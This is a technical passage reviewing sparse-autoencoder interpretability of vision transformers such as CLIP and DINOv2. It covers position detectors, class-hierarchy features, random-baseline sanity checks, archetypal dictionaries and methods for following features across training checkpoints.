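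Position detectors respond to where a patch is. Their obvious source is the position embedding. The researchers found them automatically, by measuring how much a patch's position reveals about whether a feature is active there:

$$I = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{p=1}^{T} \left[ r_p \log \frac{r_p}{r} + (1 - r_p) \log \frac{1 - r_p}{1 - r} \right].$$

Here $T$ is the number of patches, $r_p$ is the share of images in which the feature is active at patch $p$, and $r$ is the average of $r_p$ over all patches. A feature that is equally common at every patch scores zero. On a grid of 14 × 14 patches, a feature that is always active in one row and never elsewhere scores 0.26 with natural logarithms. The researchers counted every feature above 0.05 as a position detector, and report that other reasonable thresholds gave similar results.

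In early layers, these features tend to mark particular rows, columns or patches. In deeper layers they become more diffuse, probably because attention mixes information from different positions. Together they cover the whole image.

The score is an imperfect test of whether a feature represents position. A perfect detector for a single patch scores only 0.03 and would miss the threshold. A sky feature that was active at each patch in the upper half of the image in 30% of pictures, and never in the lower half, would score 0.12 and pass, even though it doesn't represent position. The hand-labelled "positional" category is stricter because it requires a fixed location regardless of what the image shows.

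### Whole-image features and groups of classes

The SAEs behind the 6,600 labels covered all tokens, nearly all of which are patch tokens. The CLS token develops differently across layers. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained a separate ReLU SAE on the CLS token at each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model. In early layers, the SAE could reconstruct the token very easily with few active features, and a linear classifier could not recognise classes from the token. The colours and lines of the early layers are therefore in the patch tokens.

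Olson and colleagues tested whether later CLS features stand for groups of classes, such as whales, as well as single classes. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree from general to specific. For each feature, they listed the classes that activate it and found the smallest WordNet group containing all of them. The feature's coverage is the share of ImageNet classes in that group that activate it. One feature in layer 24 fired for seven bird species and had a coverage of 0.119, which implies a group of 59 classes.

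Most features in layer 24 responded either to a single class or to many dissimilar ones. In layer 36, 90 features responded to more than one class and had a coverage of exactly 1. The groups of classes they responded to included whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. The paper's discussion section mentions stronger alignment with the hierarchy in early layers, which contradicts its results.

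A single unrelated class can reduce a feature's coverage to almost zero. For example, if a feature fires for every whale and also for one teapot, the smallest group that contains all these classes is very large. The count of 90 may therefore leave out features that most people would call whale features.

In a follow-up, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, compared the SAE features with simpler alternatives across all 40 layers:

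| Directions tested | Number tested | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| SAE features | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |

The SAE features match WordNet groups clearly better than chance, but only about one in a thousand matches a group almost perfectly. This is partly because few features are active in the early layers. WordNet is also just one way of grouping things, and training without labels doesn't require a network to follow it closely.

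An SAE can damage a hierarchy that exists in the network. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a general feature for tennis and a specific one for tennis rackets. A picture of a tennis racket should activate both. But an SAE has to keep its codes sparse, and it can use one fewer active feature by including the tennis direction in the racket atom and leaving the tennis feature at zero. This is called feature absorption, and it leaves the general feature inactive on the inputs that specific features cover.

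Grandien and colleagues tested several SAE methods on visual data and found that absorption systematically made the hierarchies worse. Absorption can also be gradual, with the general feature staying active but weakening as the specific one gets stronger. A bird feature that misses some birds may therefore reflect the SAE more than DINOv2.

### What changes with the training objective

The training objective seems to have little effect on the broad categories of features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that annotators found similar patterns in the supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, with low-level features giving way to objects and semantic concepts as depth increases. They also found curve and position features in all three models.

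Two networks can have equal shares of semantic features but represent different concepts. Stevens and colleagues looked for such differences between CLIP and DINOv2, using SAEs with 24,576 features trained on patch tokens from layer 11. They chose images of a concept, marked the relevant patches, and found the features most active there. They then checked which other images activated those features.

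CLIP has a feature for Brazil that responds to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another CLIP feature responds to the Brandenburg Gate, German football shirts and Oktoberfest. In DINOv2, the best candidate for a Brazil feature also fired on Brazilian images, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most were of lamps.

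Another CLIP feature responds to accidents, including car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. In DINOv2, Stevens and colleagues found features for parts of these scenes, such as crumpled metal in photographs, but none that responded to accidents across visual styles. They suggest that training on captions leads CLIP to group images that look different but have related descriptions. For example, the captions of a photograph and a cartoon of a crash may both include the word "crash".

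The CLIP examples are convincing, but the claim that DINOv2 lacks such features is harder to support because Stevens and colleagues searched by hand for a few concepts in one SAE. DINOv2 could represent Brazil with a combination of features, or with a direction that this SAE did not learn. The two networks also learned from different images, which could also explain the difference, as captions could.

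In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, on the same images with the same architecture and training configuration. The two models reached similar accuracy on ImageNet, but CLIP's embeddings captured more about object categories and text in the image, while DINO's were more responsive to colours and styles. This is good evidence that the training objective itself shifts representations in the direction Stevens and colleagues describe. It doesn't show that captions produce a Brazil feature, because Liu and colleagues compared embeddings, not SAE features.

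The neuron labels of Dorszewski and colleagues add a fourth network, the masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in hidden parts of images.

| Network | What it learns from | What stands out in the neuron labels |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | Class labels | Most different labels overall; many animals and plants in late layers |
| CLIP | Captions | About a quarter of late-layer neurons have labels for activities |
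| DINOv2 | Matching views of the same image | Places and activities peak in middle layers; objects rise steeply in the last layer |
| MAE | Filling in hidden parts | Nearly half of middle-layer neurons have labels for textures and materials; fewest different labels |

Dorszewski and colleagues attribute CLIP's activity neurons to its captions, which often describe what people are doing. MAE's many texture neurons fit its training task, since continuing a texture is a good way to fill a gap in an image. However, both explanations came after the results, and the networks also differ in their training data. There is no obvious sign that using CLIP to supply the labels biased the results towards its own neurons, as DINOv2's neurons had the highest match scores on average.

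The networks were most alike in their early layers and differed more in later ones. Features for colours and edges are useful for almost any visual task, whereas the usefulness of a feature for fishing or Brazil depends on what the network has to predict.

### Depth is not training time

All these studies examined networks that had already been trained. The progression from colours to objects is therefore an order across layers, which may differ from the order in which the features formed during training. The field's vocabulary makes the two easy to confuse. For example, when Dorszewski and colleagues write that ViTs learn simple concepts "early on", they mean in early layers.

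Gradient descent updates every layer at every step, so features at different depths could form in more than one order. Colour features might form first because object features depend on them. Rough class features could also appear in the last layers, which are closest to the loss, while the first layers are still changing, and become more precise as their inputs improve. Either order could produce the same finished network, so distinguishing them requires features from several points in training. Järve and colleagues obtained these by training SAEs on successive checkpoints.

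## How much of the code is in the network, and how much is made by the autoencoder?

An SAE trained on a checkpoint returns a dictionary whether or not the network has learned anything, and a person who looks at the ten images that most activate a feature will often find something the images have in common. So before comparing the features of two checkpoints, we need to know how much of a code the SAE would produce even if the network had learned nothing.

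Trained vision SAEs contain features that respond to real content in images clearly better than the features of untrained SAEs do. It is much less certain that the exact list of atoms comes from the network, because the list changes with the random seed and the dictionary size and depends on the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions. Some of the sharpest criticism comes from experiments on language models, so applying it to ViTs is an inference.

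### Features in untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia language models with SAEs trained on two kinds of untrained version. For the first, they used Pythia's published checkpoints from before the first training step. For the second, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed the trained models fresh noise in place of each word, so that the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

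To score a feature, a language model wrote a description of it from texts that activate it. The language model was then given texts with some words marked and judged whether the marks fitted the description. In the largest model studied, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters.

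Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the data are already sparse and a random network preserves this. Suppose an input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions. After multiplication by a random matrix $W$ it becomes

$$Wx = (WD)\,z .$$

The directions have changed, but the code $z$ is the same, and an SAE may be able to find it. The second explanation is that random networks add sparsity of their own. In toy experiments, even Gaussian noise became easier to describe with a sparse code after passing through a random two-layer network. The experiments don't show which explanation matters more.

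The first explanation probably applies to images too. An untrained ViT begins by applying a random linear map to the 768 pixel values of each patch, and natural images have sparse structure of their own. In the 1990s, Olshausen and Field showed that a sparse code for natural images explains how certain cells in the visual cortex respond. So an SAE trained on a ViT's first checkpoint should find some features that look like colours or edges. Such features come from the images and the architecture, not from training.

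Complex features are harder to dismiss on these grounds. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activate each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random models, features responded to only one or a few words at every layer. By analogy, a random ViT might well yield a feature for green patches, but is unlikely to yield one for the foreheads of many animal species. I would therefore take an object feature in a late layer as stronger evidence of learning than a colour feature in an early one, though the analogy is loose because patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary.

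Comparing later checkpoints with the first is necessary but may not be enough. The copies with randomised weights resembled the trained models more closely than Pythia's real starting weights did, and Heap and colleagues suspect that the scale of the weights is responsible. If so, some SAE measurements could change during training simply because the weights grow. A good baseline for a late checkpoint would be a random network with weights of the same scale.

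### Autoencoders with random parts

A second way to test an SAE is to freeze part of it during training, leaving the network unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested whether ordinary SAEs recover known features. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

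When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. An atom counted as a match if its cosine with the true direction was above 0.8. In a more realistic version with common and rare directions, every SAE explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other types recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

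This is a concern for research on ViTs, because both Järve and colleagues and Fel and colleagues use BatchTopK. However, the synthetic task has 32 atoms per dimension, compared with five in the ViT-Tiny SAEs, and its features are independent of each other. TopK's advantage also shrank on the language model, where Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were no easier to distinguish from random baselines than the other types were. The poor recovery of rare features is probably the more general problem. If a feature becomes more common during training, an SAE may detect it long after the network has formed it.

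Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on the language model Gemma-2-2B under three restrictions. The first kept the atoms fixed at random directions and trained only the encoder. The second fixed the encoder's detectors instead. The third and mildest let the atoms move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives the results for BatchTopK with 160 active features.

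| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, best feature | Probing, best five | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Atoms kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Atoms fixed at random | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Detectors fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Probing measures how accurately the best feature or features predict a property of the text, such as its sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether swapping feature values changes one fact in the model's answer without changing the others.

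With random atoms, the explained variance falls by half, but the best single feature loses only about 0.05 in accuracy. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the usual tests don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. This is partly because, among tens of thousands of features, one will predict almost any property fairly well by chance.

I think the conclusion is right, but the claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. Trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, with only three runs of each. In a later layer of the same model, the probing gap between trained and random atoms doubled to about 0.10.

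The baselines are also less random than they sound. An SAE with fixed atoms still has a trained encoder, which computes the feature activations that probing uses. Under the mildest restriction, an atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so such an atom can carry a good deal of learned structure. The SAE with fixed detectors is a harder test to dismiss, but only about 30% of its features reached a score of 0.7 for how well a description predicted their activity. The trained SAE's average score was 0.90.

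Korznikov and colleagues examined one ViT, a CLIP model. They compared SAEs that Joseph and colleagues had trained on layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 with SAEs of the same design but completely random weights. For features that rarely fire, they displayed images at several levels of activation. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed a clearer theme than the random ones, while many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They compared the images by eye, without scores, and didn't include the three restricted SAEs. Example images can therefore be a poor guide to features in the middle layers, where raters of other ViTs also found features harder to interpret.

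### Testing features against human annotations

Images that people have already annotated allow a stricter test. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used two datasets of such images in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. CUB has bird photographs annotated with attributes such as belly pattern, and COCO has everyday scenes with labeled objects. The researchers trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on CLIP and DINOv2 image embeddings.

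For each attribute, Klotz and colleagues search for up to three features that together fire in the images with that attribute. They score each combination by F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms. Say 10 of 100 birds have a striped belly. A feature that fires for 8 birds, 6 of them striped, has an F1 score of $2 \times 6 / (8 + 10) = 0.67$. If a second feature fires only for 3 of the remaining striped birds, the pair covers 9 of the 10 with 2 false alarms, and the score rises to 0.86. The second feature helps when an SAE has split one concept across several features. Since a larger dictionary gives more chances of a lucky match, they subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

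A match could still be a coincidence of the dataset, since a "webbed feet" feature might really detect water. The researchers therefore used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, or to remove one kind of object from a scene, while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as they should. The score on this test fell to nearly zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations, and the matching score also dropped clearly. Older measures did badly in the same comparison. One, which tests whether similar images activate a feature, barely distinguished trained from random codes, and another scored the untrained SAE higher than the trained ones.

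This is the best evidence here that training a vision SAE adds something real, because an edit that changes only the belly pattern should not change the activation of a feature that merely correlates with striped birds. However, the untrained SAE is a weaker baseline than one with fixed atoms and a trained encoder. Every SAE in the check also used embeddings from a trained network, so the result is much stronger evidence about the autoencoder than about what the ViT learned.

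More features did not always help. On CUB, TopK SAEs matched the annotations more closely as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but their response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, the edit scores of TopK and BatchTopK SAEs also declined in the largest dictionaries. All the SAEs scored well below linear classifiers trained directly on the embeddings with the same annotations, so the embeddings hold information about these attributes that the SAEs don't isolate in a few features.

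Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, test whether a description of a feature predicts its activations, instead of using fixed annotations. They cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid of squares and had a captioning model describe every square. A language model used the captions and a feature's activations to guess what the feature stands for, then predicted its activations on new images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

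In tests of 27 combinations of three SAE types, three image networks and three datasets, every SAE explained at least 89% of the variance, but the average scores were only 0.02 to 0.43. Shuffling the captions lowered one configuration's score from 0.35 to about zero, so the score does depend on which caption goes with which image. In a small survey, the method's scores for 14 images correlated with those of human participants at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). That interval is too wide to show how closely the method tracks human judgement, and the survey covered only two features, branches and water.

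A low score can come from a poor feature or from a caption that leaves out exactly what the feature detects, and Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell the two apart. The average score also depended heavily on the type of SAE. For the supervised ViT, it was between 0.02 and 0.05 for TopK and between 0.28 and 0.42 for an SAE that selects its features one after another, which is evidence against treating the score as a property of the ViT.

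Their other main result is that the usual measures of SAE quality mostly don't agree with each other or with the new score. They also found that sparser codes came with more strongly overlapping atoms, whereas under the linear representation hypothesis codes should be sparse and atoms nearly orthogonal. But nearly all the variation in sparsity comes from the choice of SAE. On each patch, about half of all features were active in the ReLU SAEs, a fifth in the TopK ones and under 1% in the third type. The correlation therefore mostly reflects differences between the three types, and codes with half their entries active are a poor test of a hypothesis about sparsity.

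The result also depends on the version of the hypothesis. Chiaburu and colleagues require each direction to match a concept people understand. A ViT could satisfy the version with many atoms, small overlaps and few nonzero coefficients even if nobody could describe its features.

### The same data, a different dictionary

If an SAE uncovers directions that exist in the network, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tested this by changing only the random seed. They paired each atom $D_i$ of one dictionary with an atom $D'_{\pi(i)}$ of the other, choosing the pairing $\pi$ that gives the highest average similarity over all $c$ atoms:

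$$\mathrm{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} \left| D_i \cdot D'_{\pi(i)} \right| .$$

Dictionaries from different training runs of TopK SAEs on DINOv2 had a similarity score of about 0.5, where identical dictionaries score 1. In one example, the closest match in another run to the second most important feature for the class "rabbit" had a cosine similarity of 0.58. Changing 5 or 10% of the training data had a similar effect.

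Fel and colleagues read the 0.5, as a first approximation, as half the concepts surviving and half being replaced by unrelated ones, but the average would also be 0.5 if every atom had turned by 60 degrees. The score is well above chance, since two sets of 32,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would score only around 0.15. Whichever reading is right, a change in the dictionary between two checkpoints is evidence of a change in the network only if it exceeds what a new seed produces.

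The instability arises because many different dictionaries reconstruct the data about equally well. The proposed remedy, an archetypal SAE, requires every atom to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. These averages form the convex hull of the data, which for three points in a plane is the triangle between them. Unlike an ordinary SAE, an archetypal SAE can't place an atom far from every activation the network produces.

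Strictly keeping atoms inside the hull reduces accuracy somewhat, so a relaxed version lets them move slightly outside it. Fel and colleagues report that this version reconstructs as well as standard SAEs and is about as stable as older dictionary methods. They also find more structured dictionaries on two new benchmarks, which test whether an SAE recovers the directions a classifier uses and whether it separates objects in artificial image mixtures.

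Stability is useful for comparing checkpoints, but a stable method can still find the wrong features. Principal component analysis, for example, returns the same directions every time, yet few people take them for the network's own features. Restricting directions to the hull of real activations may also introduce an error. If snouts always come with fur, every real activation that contains a snout also contains fur, so no average of these activations gives a direction for snouts alone.

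### The shape of a 32,000-atom dictionary

For *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues built a DINOv2 dictionary of 32,000 atoms with an archetypal SAE, using eight active features per token. They reduced the activations from 1.4 million ImageNet images to 128,000 cluster centres, then made each atom a weighted average of these centres. Each image gives 261 tokens: 256 patches, the CLS token and four registers, which are extra tokens that don't represent any patch.

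The dictionary departs in several ways from a neat version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all features would be rare and all atoms nearly perpendicular. Three features fire across the entire dataset and mark whether a token is on the left, right or bottom of the image. Many atoms form tight clusters, and some come in nearly opposite pairs, such as white and black shirts or vertical and horizontal lines. The dictionary as a whole also concentrates in fewer dimensions than random directions would.

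The objection based on opposite pairs is the weakest of these. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues produces such pairs when features are sparse. An even simpler explanation is that the SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs two atoms to describe a single quantity that runs from dark to light.

The clusters may also come partly from the autoencoder. Fel and colleagues suggest that an SAE trained on squared error will spend more atoms on the directions in which activations vary most. Restricting atoms to the convex hull adds to this, since an average of activations tends to lie where the activations lie. Random directions are therefore too easy a comparison, and random points inside the hull would be more informative. How often features fire together was only weakly correlated with how similar their directions are (0.28), although a stronger link might be expected.

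Some evidence comes from studying the network's tokens directly, without an SAE. A linear decoder can read a patch's exact position from its token until about layer 8, and less and less after that. By the last layers, the position information has shrunk to roughly two dimensions, which is what a pair of coordinates would need. Within one image, neighbouring patches also have smoothly changing vectors, even after the researchers remove the position information. A list of separate on-or-off features is an awkward way to describe quantities that vary continuously like these, so here the departure from that simple picture does seem to be in the network.

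### Regions instead of directions

Fel and colleagues propose an alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It groups the atoms, now called archetypes, into $m$ separate sets $T_1, \dots, T_m$. A token's vector is a sum over a small selection $S$ of these sets, and each set contributes a weighted average of its members:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j \in T_i} z_j\, a_j, \qquad z_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j \in T_i} z_j = 1 \ \text{ for each } i \in S .$$

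For a token on a rabbit, one set of archetypes might contribute a mixture of animals close to "rabbit", another a position between left and right, and a third a depth between foreground and background. Within each set, more of one archetype means less of the others, so the possible mixtures fill a bounded region, whereas a feature can grow without limit along a sparse direction. The Minkowski sum of several regions is the set of all points obtained by adding one point from each.

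The argument for this comes from attention. Each head $h$ averages its value vectors $v_{h,i}$ with the attention weights $\alpha_{h,i}$, so its output lies in their convex hull. A linear map $W_h$ moves the hull but keeps the weights. The layer then adds the heads together:

$$y = \sum_h \sum_i \alpha_{h,i}\, W_h v_{h,i} .$$

Suppose one head can mix only $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and another only $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Each head's outputs fill a line segment, and the sums of the two heads' outputs fill a square.

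The derivation is correct, but it doesn't fully establish the hypothesis. The hypothesis assumes a fixed set of archetypes, but the value vectors come from the image being processed, so the corners of each region change from image to image. Every head contributes to every token, so nothing keeps the number of active sets small. The residual stream also contains the outputs of the feedforward layers, which the derivation doesn't account for.

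Fel and colleagues call their tests "compatible evidence, not proof". In one test, they moved between two tokens in a straight line and found that the path soon left the region where real tokens lie. A path that hopped between neighbouring tokens stayed close to that region, which was almost guaranteed by how the path was built. This result isn't evidence for regions over directions. A sum of convex regions is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points stays inside. The regions account can explain the result only by assuming that different tokens use different sets of regions, or that real tokens fill the regions unevenly. Sparse directions predict the same result, because the midpoint between two tokens with different active features has all of those features at half strength.

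In the second test, weighted averages of ten archetypes per image reconstructed the tokens about as well as the SAE did. However, the archetypes were specific to each image, while the SAE had to use one dictionary for all images. Ten points span at most nine dimensions, so the test confirms that the tokens of a single image lie close to a small, low-dimensional region. It doesn't show that the same archetypes recur across images, or that tokens are sums of weighted averages from several sets of archetypes.

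A better test would look for the trade-off that the hypothesis predicts, in which the weights in a set always add up to the same total. For now, the DINOv2 data give good reason to doubt that sparse directions fully describe the representation, but only weak reason to prefer this particular replacement. DINOv2 may also be a case that favours the hypothesis. During training, it compares its outputs with 128,000 learned prototypes, which Fel and colleagues think encourages tokens to become mixtures of landmarks. A ViT trained on class labels has no such prototypes, so only the argument from attention applies to it.

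## How can a feature be followed from one checkpoint to another?

An SAE numbers its features arbitrarily. If unit 17 of the SAE for epoch 100 responds to dogs' snouts, unit 17 of the SAE for epoch 200 may respond to grass. Matching features by their directions isn't reliable either, because the network may have rotated the snout feature between the two epochs. An SAE's dictionary also depends on its random seed, so two SAEs can differ even where the network hasn't changed.

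To follow a feature across checkpoints, we need a rule for when features from two checkpoints count as the same. Järve and colleagues treat two features as similar if they respond to the same images. Researchers who study language models have also passed one SAE along from checkpoint to checkpoint, or trained a single dictionary on many checkpoints at once. Each method produces different errors, some of which look just like a feature forming, disappearing or moving.

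### Why not compare whole layers?

The simplest approach skips features and compares entire representations. A standard measure is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment). Run the same images through two layers, store the resulting vectors as the rows of $X$ and $Y$, subtract the mean of each column, and compute

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It stays the same if we rotate either space or multiply all its vectors by a constant, which suits the residual stream with its arbitrary coordinates.

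We can't determine from CKA which features two layers share. Suppose features $a$, $b$ and $c$ are uncorrelated, and one layer represents $a$ and $b$ in perpendicular directions while another does the same with $a$ and $c$. If $a$ has twice the standard deviation of the others, CKA is 16/17, or 0.94, although the layers share only one of their two features. If both layers instead represent $a$ and $b$, but $a$ has twice the standard deviation of $b$ in one layer and half in the other, CKA is 8/17, or 0.47, although the layers share both features.

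Järve and colleagues found a similar loss of detail in ViT-Tiny. Measured from layer 8 at epoch 1, CKA showed one general trend across layers and epochs, but individual features changed in quite different ways. They also caution that CKA between layers may be high partly because the residual stream carries the same vector forward.

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) object to single-number measures for the same reason in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*. For each concept found in one vision model, they train a sparse linear regression to predict its strength in each image from another model's activations, then correlate the predicted and actual strengths. They compared finished networks, such as a small and a large ViT, but the method would also work for checkpoints. The method can't miss a feature just because a second SAE failed to learn it. However,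 a good prediction shows only that the information is linearly available, and the regression may have assembled it from several other features.

### Two scores for one feature

Järve and colleagues train a separate SAE for each layer at each checkpoint. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) also uses SAEs to study features across layers and checkpoints, but in language models.

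For ImageNet, the researchers run the 50,000 validation images through the network and record how strongly each feature responds to each image. A feature's 50,000 responses make up its activation profile. They compare two profiles using Spearman correlation, which replaces the activations with their ranks and computes the Pearson correlation of those ranks. Doubling a feature's activation on every image doesn't change the score, because the ranks stay the same.

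Now take feature $k$ from a reference point $A$, meaning one layer at one epoch, and look for it at another point $B$. The fixed-SAE score applies the SAE from $A$ to the activations at $B$ and asks whether unit $k$ still responds to the same images. The best-match score uses the SAE trained at $B$ and takes the highest correlation with any of its features. With $\rho$ for Spearman correlation,

$$s_{\text{fixed}} = \rho\big(z_k^{A},\, z_k^{B \leftarrow A}\big), \qquad s_{\text{match}} = \max_j\, \rho\big(z_k^{A},\, z_j^{B}\big), \qquad r_k = \max(s_{\text{fixed}},\, s_{\text{match}}).$$

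Here $z_k^{B \leftarrow A}$ is the profile that unit $k$ of the reference SAE produces at $B$.

The larger score is kept because the two fail in different circumstances. If the network has rotated a snout feature, the old detector no longer works and the fixed-SAE score drops, but a new SAE can still find the feature in its new direction. If the new SAE does not learn the feature, the old detector may still detect it. A feature seems absent only when both scores are low.

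### From scores to a path through the layers

Repeating this comparison across the grid gives a heatmap for each reference feature. Järve and colleagues summarise it in several steps.

1. **Threshold.** They set negative scores to zero and ignore every score that isn't above half the feature's highest score away from the reference point.
2. **Layer centre.** At each epoch, they give each remaining layer $\ell$ a weight proportional to $e^{S_\ell}$, where $S_\ell$ is its score. The weights $P_\ell$ add up to one, and the centre is the weighted average of the layer numbers.
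3. **Localization.** This measures how concentrated the weights are: $\lambda = 1 + \sum_\ell P_\ell \ln P_\ell \,/ \ln 12$ for a network with 12 layers. It equals 1 if only one layer remains and 0 if all 12 have equal weight.
4. **Drift.** This is the layer centre over the last 5% of the epochs in which the feature is active, minus the centre over the first 5%. Epochs in which the weights have a standard deviation of more than four layers don't count.
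5. **Stability.** The anchor is the layer where the feature spends most of its active time, giving more weight to epochs with high scores and strong localization. Stability is the share of this weighted time that the feature spends within one layer of the anchor.

The labels depend on these cutoffs:

| Label | Mean localization | Drift, in layers | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | below 0.5 | any | any |
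| Migrating earlier | at least 0.5 | below −1 | any |
| Migrating deeper | at least 0.5 | above 1 | any |
| Stable | at least 0.5 | between −0.5 and 0.5 | at least 0.7 |

Features that meet none of these conditions get no label. Järve and colleagues present the cutoffs as practical choices, not as results derived from theory.

For example, suppose a feature's highest score away from the reference point is 0.6, so the threshold is 0.3. In the first half of training it scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 at layers 6, 7 and 8. In the second half it scores 0.6 and 0.4 at layers 4 and 5. All its other scores are below the threshold.

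The early weights are 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31, which puts the centre at layer 7. The late weights are 0.55 and 0.45, so the centre is $4 \times 0.55 + 5 \times 0.45 = 4.45$, a drift of −2.55 layers. Localization is 0.56 early and 0.72 late, well above the cutoff for spread features, so the feature counts as migrating to earlier layers. The anchor is layer 4, but the stability is only 0.48.

A feature is labeled spread when its average localization is below 0.5, which corresponds to roughly four or more layers. If $k$ layers have equal weight, localization is $1 - \ln k / \ln 12$, which is 0.56 for three layers and 0.44 for four. Unequal scores don't change this much. All scores lie between 0 and 1, so no layer can have more than 2.72 times the weight of another, which is too small a difference to raise localization above 0.5 for four layers. At any single epoch, localization is therefore below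 0.5 exactly when four or more layers pass the threshold. The layer count is only approximate for the label because the label uses an average over epochs.

The migration figures exclude some features that move between layers. For example, a feature detectable at layers 7 to 11 early in training and at layers 2 to 6 later has moved five layers, but it counts as spread rather than migrating.

The threshold can also matter more than the scores. Suppose a feature scores 0.6 at layer 7 and 0.31 at layer 4, with a threshold of 0.3. Its centre is at 5.7. If the lower score falls by just 0.02, to 0.29, layer 4 drops out and the centre jumps to 7, which is more than the one-layer shift required for migration. Measuring drift over several epochs reduces this problem for scores that fluctuate, but not for a score that settles just above or below the threshold.

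Järve and colleagues also date when features emerge and disappear. They count a feature as emerged once it stays above its threshold in some layer for three consecutive sampled checkpoints, and as having disappeared once it stays below the threshold for five, provided it doesn't return. They sample every epoch within a window of about 100 epochs around the reference epoch, but only every tenth epoch elsewhere. A feature that lasts 15 epochs is therefore easy to detect near its reference epoch, but outside the window those epochs contain at most two sampled checkpoints, too few for it to count as emerged.

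### What can go wrong with the scores

Taking the best of up to 960 matches raises the score even when the reference feature is absent. Chance contributes little to this, because with 50,000 images the highest of 960 correlations between unrelated profiles would typically be about 0.015, or somewhat more for very rare features. The larger problem is that the best match may be a related feature rather than the same one.

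Suppose the reference feature fires only on the 50 validation images of one class. A feature at another checkpoint fires on that class and four similar ones, 250 images in all. If we ignore differences in strength, their correlation is 0.45. If the reference feature's best score elsewhere is 0.8, its threshold is 0.4, and the broader feature counts as a match. Features for each of the five classes could match this broad feature, and the method would date all five to when the broad feature appeared. Some features that seem to form early may therefore have only a more general precursor at that point.

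Because the threshold is relative, it does not exclude features without a real match. If a feature never scores above 0.1 elsewhere, a score of 0.06 counts as presence. Weak background matches probably occur in many layers at once, so most of these features should get the spread label instead of inflating the migration counts. SAEs for deeper layers and later epochs also tend to have more live features, so there are more candidates there and more chances of a high score. If this has any effect, it should pull late trajectories towards deeper layers.

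Järve and colleagues report no baseline score for features that don't correspond. Their scores would be easier to interpret alongside scores against SAEs from an untrained ViT and against SAEs trained on the same activations with a new seed. The researchers acknowledge that stronger claims would need several seeds.

Ties are another problem they mention with Spearman correlation. With 32 of 960 features active per image, an average feature is at zero for about 97% of the images, which all tie for the lowest rank. If two such features fire on exactly the same images but rank them in opposite order of strength, their correlation is still above 0.99. For sparse features, the score therefore depends almost entirely on which images they fire on, and hardly at all on how strongly they fire. A score of 0.6 between two features of average sparsity means that about 61% of the images that activate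 one also activate the other.

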